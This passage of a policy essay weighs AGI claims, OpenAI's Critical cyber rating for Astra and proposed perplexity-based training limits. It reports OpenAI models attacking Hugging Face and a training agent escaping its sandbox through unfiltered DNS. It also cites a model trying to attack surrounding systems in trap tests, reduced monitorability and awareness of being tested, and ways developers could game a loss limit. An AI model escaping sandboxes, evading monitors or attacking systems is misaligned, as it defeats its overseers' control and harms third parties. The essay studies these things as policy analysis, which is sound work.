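A week after the launch, the AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, ranging from Alan Turing's conversation test to Atari games, robotics and self-driving cars. Many of these tests had never been run on Astra. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't account for, the Society used evidence about earlier GPT models.

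The most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent enters an unfamiliar environment without written instructions and has to work out the goal, how things behave and what to do. The ARC Prize organisation measured Astra's score at 62.7% with the neutral software it uses for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

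Both scores are legitimate. The neutral software allows a fair comparison between companies, and the adapter probably gives a better idea of what Astra can do. But if a law had defined AGI as 80% on this test, Astra would have qualified under one set-up and not the other. Franzen recounts that in August Nvidia reported 100% on the test's public environments without Astra, using its own agent software. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

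The comparison also includes a list of ten very different tasks that Gary Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They range from following the plot of a new film to writing a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus cited the list in his response to Huang. The list is a better basis for a trigger than most definitions of AGI, because Marcus and Brundage set the threshold in advance and a system can fail two tasks and still pass, although someone would still have to judge whether the book was good enough.

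Astra did not lead its rivals on general scores either. TechSpot noted that it trailed several of Anthropic's Claude models on the Intelligence Index and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which Astra scored 57.2%. Judged by those two tests, some Claude models had at least as good a claim to be AGI.

OpenAI also had a more capable system than Astra. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said that a stronger internal model had produced the solution and that Astra had then formalised and checked the proof. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with what several have done together. The episode also suggests that a trigger for AGI would have to cover unreleased models, because OpenAI was already using a stronger one while people argued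 about whether Astra was AGI.

### What followed from each label

Brockman's claim led to no new safeguards. OpenAI planned to roll out less restrictive safeguards for Astra within weeks, according to Information Age. The claim did not trigger an outside examination either, because the federal review before release was voluntary and did not depend on AGI.

The cybersecurity rating was different. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each dangerous ability it covers. The company may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must do so while it is still developing the model, even if it never plans to release it. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

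- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that use them.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also set up automatic monitors to read Astra's reasoning during training and testing and interrupt risky actions. Because OpenAI acted on this possibility, its precautions began more than three weeks before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level.

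OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack on a well-defended browser. The attack ran commands on the user's computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

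A working attack is visible in somewhat the way Kapoor and Narayanan say the bomb was, because it either takes over the machine or it doesn't. The definition still contains vague words, such as "many" and "hardened", but two experts who disagreed about Astra could at least rerun the attack. They couldn't check in that way whether a system is "generally smarter than humans", a phrase OpenAI has used to define AGI.

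OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Neither version included the most advanced cyber abilities, which the company kept for a small group of testers. Altman said the release took longer than he had hoped, although only 27 days had passed since the August announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own flaws.

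### How much credit the rating deserves

OpenAI was also cautious that summer because its models had attacked Hugging Face. After the attack, it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger training runs until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the attack and the possible Critical rating as reasons to strengthen its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how long the rating alone would have delayed Astra.

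OpenAI also assessed itself throughout. Under its framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders, who were keen to release Astra, therefore had the final say below board level on whether it was safe to release.

The threshold also came too late for the attack on Hugging Face. The models responsible must have been below it, because Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and had no part in the attack. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the models were running in an internal cyber test.

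The threshold measures what a model can do, but the attack also depended on what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI later built a trap from the hardest tasks in the same test, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra, which is more capable at hacking, never tried. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline in monitorability serious, as Axios reported at the launch.

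### The second pause in training

On 20 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, another of its agents got out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it was training. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details from OpenAI's technical account. The agent was practising web searches and tried to reach search engines directly, but failed. It then reached a public chatbot because the sandbox did not properly filter DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.

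OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the training task after two and a half hours. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones but still paused the training and evaluation of its latest models, and any use of them with tools. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

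| Event in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, disclosed in July | Paused certain training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer |
| 7 August: Astra might be Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security, and added tests before release |
| 1 September: Astra is Critical | Kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers |
| 3 September: Brockman's AGI claim | Added no safeguard |
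| 20 September: agent escapes its sandbox | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models |

The September pause was triggered by an incident rather than a finding about any model's capability. Responding to an incident can't prevent that incident, but a small one can warn of a larger one. In this case, the agent had only reached a chatbot. If OpenAI closed the gap before a more dangerous system found it, the pause gave useful lead time. Relying on incidents for warning only works if minor ones come first and someone notices them.

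Both escapes pose problems for Kapoor and Narayanan. Their argument that effects take decades fits economic growth much better than hacking, since Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's models to be attacked by them. Their separation of capability from power also looks weaker, because OpenAI had limited what these systems could access and the systems used their abilities to get past those limits.

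Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that both sandboxes were badly built and that engineers can build better ones. The quick alarm in September partly supports that answer. But OpenAI had just spent weeks on this problem and had strong reasons to get it right. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to a longer essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

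### Lines that mark no natural break

AGI could still be a useful trigger even if nothing special happens when it is reached. Ages of majority and speed limits work well enough, although people don't suddenly mature at eighteen and a car at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 29. The lack of a sharp break even helps, because when danger rises smoothly, a trigger in slightly the wrong place does little harm, whereas one set just beyond a sudden jump in danger could be disastrous.

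This is a good answer to the claim that a milestone needs sudden effects, but it doesn't answer the complaint about visibility. Speed limits work because a police officer can measure a car's speed and the driver can check it on the dashboard. AGI has no comparable measurement, and the disagreements about it are large. In the surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, two definitions that sound nearly the same had median forecast dates 69 years apart. The speed-limit argument therefore supports triggers with an agreed measurement, such as training compute or a fixed list of tasks, much more than it supports using AGI as a trigger.

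### Whether AI research could bring a real break

Abilities could still jump before anyone had time to adapt. If AI could do most AI research, each generation of models might build a better one faster. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this. They point out that AI already did a significant part of AI research in 2025, and they expect limits on computing power, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas to slow progress. But they admit they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for this kind of self-improvement.

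That admission matters more now than when they made it. Earlier models helped significantly to supervise Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that, on the company's own measures, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than Sol had improved on its predecessor. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress, a judgment based partly on a forecast. These developments make the early warning more urgent, though they don't establish that progress will run away.

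AGI isn't necessarily a good warning of self-improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it. The evidence so far supports them, since Fable 5.2 still fell short on most freelance work when Anthropic made its announcement. A trigger for runaway research should be a domain-specific threshold that measures research.

### What a claim without a duty can show

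Defenders of an AGI trigger can fairly object that Astra is a poor test of whether such a trigger works. Nobody had promised to do anything when AGI arrived, so it is unsurprising that nothing happened. OpenAI's cyber rating had consequences because the company had written them down in advance, and it could have attached the same consequences to AGI.

Suppose OpenAI had promised to stop selling any model that reached AGI until an independent board approved its safety plan. If the promise depended on OpenAI's own declaration that a model was AGI, Brockman would have had a strong reason to keep his opinion to himself, and Altman could have repeated that the term was meaningless. If the board had made that decision, it would have had two ARC-AGI-3 scores 37 points apart and no accepted test to choose between them. To reach a verdict, it would have had to pick a definition first, and OpenAI would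 have fought over that choice.

A duty triggered by Brockman's claim would also have started too late to cover Astra's last month of development. The cyber precautions began 27 days before he spoke. A board that tested the model during training could have acted sooner.

The comparison also favours the cyber threshold more than it might favour thresholds for other dangers, because hacking is a recognisable task that evaluators can watch a model do. The sandbox escape in September was an early form of loss of control, which has no single task to test. The Critical rating was no more useful in that case than the AGI claim, since OpenAI paused because its monitors caught an agent somewhere it should not have been.

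## Limits set by how well a model predicts text: the OpenAI proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, two months after OpenAI's second pause in training, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit for how well their models predict text, and not go past it until people had better ways to monitor what the models do. This trigger requires no definition of AGI or list of dangers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He also wants limits, but he thinks this one could stop a weaker model and let a stronger one through. Both men published internal figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

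### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. Pretraining loss is the model's average error when predicting tokens in text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

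L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L, so the two measure the same thing on different scales. OpenAI publishes L and calls it log-perplexity.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 0.77. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.15, meaning the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Models that predict text better have lower loss, so a limit of 0.70 would forbid models with a loss below that.

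Loss rewards justified confidence as well as correct guesses. A model that ranks the correct token first ten times out of ten, but with a probability of only 51% each time, has a loss of 0.67. A model that ranks the correct token first nine times with a probability of 90%, and gives it 5% the tenth time, has a much lower loss of 0.39, even though it made a mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the most accurate.

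### Why two equally good models can get different scores

Companies use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. For example, company A's tokeniser might cut a 600-byte piece of code (a byte is roughly one character) into 200 tokens, and company B's might cut it into 250. If both companies' models give the whole text the same probability, they predict it equally well, and the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the same total, say 180.

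| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 180 | 180 |
| Tokens | 200 | 250 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Bytes | 600 | 600 |
| Loss per byte | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would stop company B and let company A continue. Dividing by bytes instead removes the difference, because the text has the same number of bytes however it is tokenised. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* makes an equivalent correction. It multiplies the number of tokens by the logarithm of the perplexity to get the total loss, then puts every model on one tokeniser's scale.

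This problem affects OpenAI and Anthropic. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of the proposal that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the arithmetic, but Manheim objected as much to OpenAI's conduct, since a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rival to explain why the first draft is unfair.

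### Why Pachocki chose this measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process: training a model to predict or compress a huge body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because text can be compressed by giving short codes to the tokens a model rates as likely and long codes to the unlikely ones, so better predictions produce a smaller file. Predicting well also seems to take some understanding. Someone who has worked out what a program does will guess its next line better than someone who only knows the programming language.

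On this view, loss is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of general ability. 机器之心 also summarises its practical advantages. Loss is a single number, and it doesn't saturate as exams do, because a model can nearly always predict a little better. It might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that may carry risks of its own.

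OpenAI backed the argument with the losses of its own models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of them, and 机器之心 gives the loss for OpenAI's unreleased model. The right-hand column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
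|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small increases in probability came with large changes in what the models could do. Nobody could have told from the probabilities alone that models would begin producing new mathematics at 47%. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear at 68% to 70% either, and says that developers may not be testing for it today. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which probabilities.

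Pachocki expects current ways of checking models to get worse as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

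Manheim defines the milestone less clearly than any other part of his proposal, though it would matter most. A new kind of monitor might work in laboratory tests but fail on a model trying to evade it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will find out soon.

### How soon a limit would apply

The figures are OpenAI's measurements of loss for 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

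If OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November and the faster trend holds, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months (0.032/0.156 of a year) and 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken nearly a year and a half. Companies that want a limit at the top of Pachocki's range have not yet agreed on a unit, and they may have until early 2027 to agree on the limit.

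The faster trend is uncertain. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code may exaggerate their progress. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the new tokeniser it adopted with GPT-4o.

### What Altman and Brockman added

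Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the proposal in an essay on 30 November. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, and they want every leading developer to commit to the same. According to Constantin, the essay has two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer should show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold.

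The essay describes perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and makes the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It presents the September pause as evidence of how much a company loses by being cautious alone.

But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what the penalty would be for a company that doesn't. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit. Of the five parts of a trigger, OpenAI has supplied a measurement and a consequence (stop until monitoring improves), but the consequence depends on an undefined milestone, so a rival could endorse both texts without changing its plans for the next year.

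### Support and doubts

METR's staff were mostly pleased. Ajeya Cotra was very glad that OpenAI had published the data, and called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was less sure that it was the right measure for slowing AI down, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

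A limit on loss has an advantage over the compute thresholds in American law because it still applies to a developer that trains an equally good model with fewer operations.

Both remarks appear in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The newsletter's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the measure but names two obvious problems. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, so it misses at least half the picture. Scores also vary with tokenisers, training methods and data, which makes them hard to compare or regulate. He would be content at first to see how each company's scores change over time, and he calls on Anthropic to publish its figures.

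### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan (2026) replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees with Pachocki that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but has doubts about using it as a limit.

He published two series. One is pretraining loss since Claude 1. The other is the finished models' scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures for 2026, as 机器之心 reports them:

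| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so although Anthropic's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's, its models do not necessarily predict three times better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Comparing slopes could also mislead if the companies count in different units, since a fall of 0.02 per byte is a much larger improvement than a fall of 0.02 per token, so it would be safer to compare percentage changes.

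Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch AI's public one. Epoch AI's September ranking put Fable 5 at 162.48, more than seven points below Anthropic's figure, so a legal threshold of 165 would have covered the model on Anthropic's index but not on Epoch AI's. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's index, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the set-up customers get.

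The table mostly supports Pachocki. Ranking the seven models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by the index, except for the August model. But the same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain on the index. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while loss fell by 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 while loss fell by 0.011. A regulator who saw only the losses would have thought the second improvement was more than five times as large as the first.

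### What loss misses

Kaplan's strongest objection is that pretraining loss cannot register anything a model learns afterwards, and since 2024 developers have made large gains with reinforcement learning. OpenAI itself notes that letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its perplexity. Kaplan scored four of OpenAI's older models on Anthropic's index and set the results beside OpenAI's own losses:

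| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have broken it, because 0.876 is below 0.88, while the much more capable o3 would have stayed well within it.

Moving the limit doesn't help. A limit of 0.903 would have stopped o3 and GPT-4.5 but allowed o1, which scores 5.5 points higher than GPT-4.5. A limit of 0.91 would have stopped all four models, including GPT-4o, the weakest by ten points. No limit on loss could have stopped o3 while allowing GPT-4.5, or separated GPT-4o from o1.

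Anthropic's models from the same period show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Mowshowitz had already noticed that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The rate of progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled during those years, which a regulator could not have seen by watching loss.

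The mismatch was reversed in 2026. According to 机器之心, METR found that the public index had accelerated much less than OpenAI's loss. Loss would therefore have given too little warning in 2024 and perhaps too much in 2026.

Pachocki's proposal partly answers Kaplan, because it would base limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's examples are decisive against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against a rule that combines loss with other conditions. Those other conditions would have to cover models like o3, and OpenAI has not said what they would be.

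### Making the number look worse

Companies try to score well on benchmarks to attract customers, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to score badly, which Kaplan thinks would be easy. 机器之心 describes several methods. A developer could change how it shrinks the model's adjustments at the end of pretraining, which affects the final loss. It could add other training goals, or use a method that does not predict one token at a time. It could also let the format of the test text drift away from the format the model trained on. The model need not be any weaker after reinforcement learning.

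This can happen without anyone deliberately cheating, because engineers choosing between two equally good training recipes will tend to pick the one that keeps the company under the limit.

The simplest trick would be to make the model less confident. If it gave a correct token a probability of 80% instead of 90%, its loss on that token would double, from 0.11 to 0.22, but its best guess would stay the same. An auditor could undo this by rescaling the probabilities. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives a more extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

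Customers never see pretraining loss, so nobody complains if it gets worse. A developer can lower its score on a general capability index, however, only by selling a worse product or by lying, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

Stein-Perlman also thinks perplexity is easy to manipulate. Manheim accepts that a company could easily sabotage its own score if it wanted to, but he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. He may be right about ordinary benchmarks, which developers can train for. But training for a benchmark makes a model look stronger, and a developer trying to stay under a limit would want its model to look weaker.

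Independent testers could reduce the problem by writing fresh test text after each model's training data cutoff, keeping it secret, running the test themselves and scoring it per byte. This would deal with the choice of text, the tokeniser and much of the format problem, but a developer could still deliberately train a slightly worse predictor and make up the difference later.

### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

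Kaplan also expects that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would start with a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it with far more reinforcement learning. They might even add ordinary text prediction to this later stage, where the limit would not count it.

He thinks that could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings with automatic rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, for instance by rewarding a passed test no matter how the model passed it, heavy training makes the model better at doing the wrong thing. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

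Kaplan supports the argument with automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest pretraining to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger the pretrained model, the better it behaved. Kaplan rightly calls this finding preliminary. It rests on only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what a limit would change.

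OpenAI worries instead that lower loss makes models harder to monitor. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning can catch less. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan concedes all this but replies that the monitoring models will improve along with the models they monitor. He judges unlimited reinforcement learning on a capped base to be the greater risk.

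Neither company has evidence that settles this. A model can become dangerous because it learned bad habits through practice or because it can reason without leaving a record. A limit on loss would make the first danger more likely and the second less likely.

### How much a limit would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov, of the research group Aether, tried to estimate how fast models would keep improving if pretraining stopped advancing. He used open-weight models because anyone can download them and measure their loss. His sample has 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each pretrained model's loss on text from after its training cutoff and corrected for differences between tokenisers.

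He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, it predicts that a model released a year later will score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models under the limit would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov points out that this doesn't make the proposal bad, since it would still slow progress and may even slow it by the right amount.

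His formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The result barely changed when he measured loss on web text, code or a miscellaneous mixture, which somewhat eases Ord's worry about code. The estimate changed more when he looked at only one laboratory's models, though 52% stayed within the margins of error.

The main weakness of Ivanov's estimate is that no developer in his data was under a limit. They divided their effort between pretraining and later training as they liked. If a limit pushed all their effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, models would probably improve faster than 52% of the old rate. But reinforcement learning might run out of easy gains on a fixed base model, and then they would improve more slowly than that. Ivanov says he doesn't know how well the estimate transfers.

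A limit also doesn't restrict research on better pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could look for better ways to train models during the wait. When the limit lifted, they could apply all these methods at once, and capability might jump. Stein-Perlman makes a similar point and adds that a foreign state could steal the accumulated methods and suddenly end the slowdown. He would rather limit companies' computing power or, failing that, make them wait before using new models.

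### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: the general capability of the finished model, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people remain. These would cover reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. They would also be harder to manipulate, because a company would have to hide progress in several places.

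These measures bring back some old difficulties. Anthropic's own threshold for faster AI research depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, and tests of evasion are least reliable when a model is good at evasion. Somebody would still have to choose a value for each measure and decide what happens when the measures disagree, as they would have for GPT-4.5 and o3.

Kaplan's answer to the lack of a verifier is more concrete than the one in OpenAI's essay. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's and can test models before release. Kaplan connects the measures to an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After finishing a new internal model, a company would wait some number of days before using it for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators could examine it first. The delay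 would apply to every new frontier model, whatever its loss, so no company could avoid it by making a model's predictions look worse.
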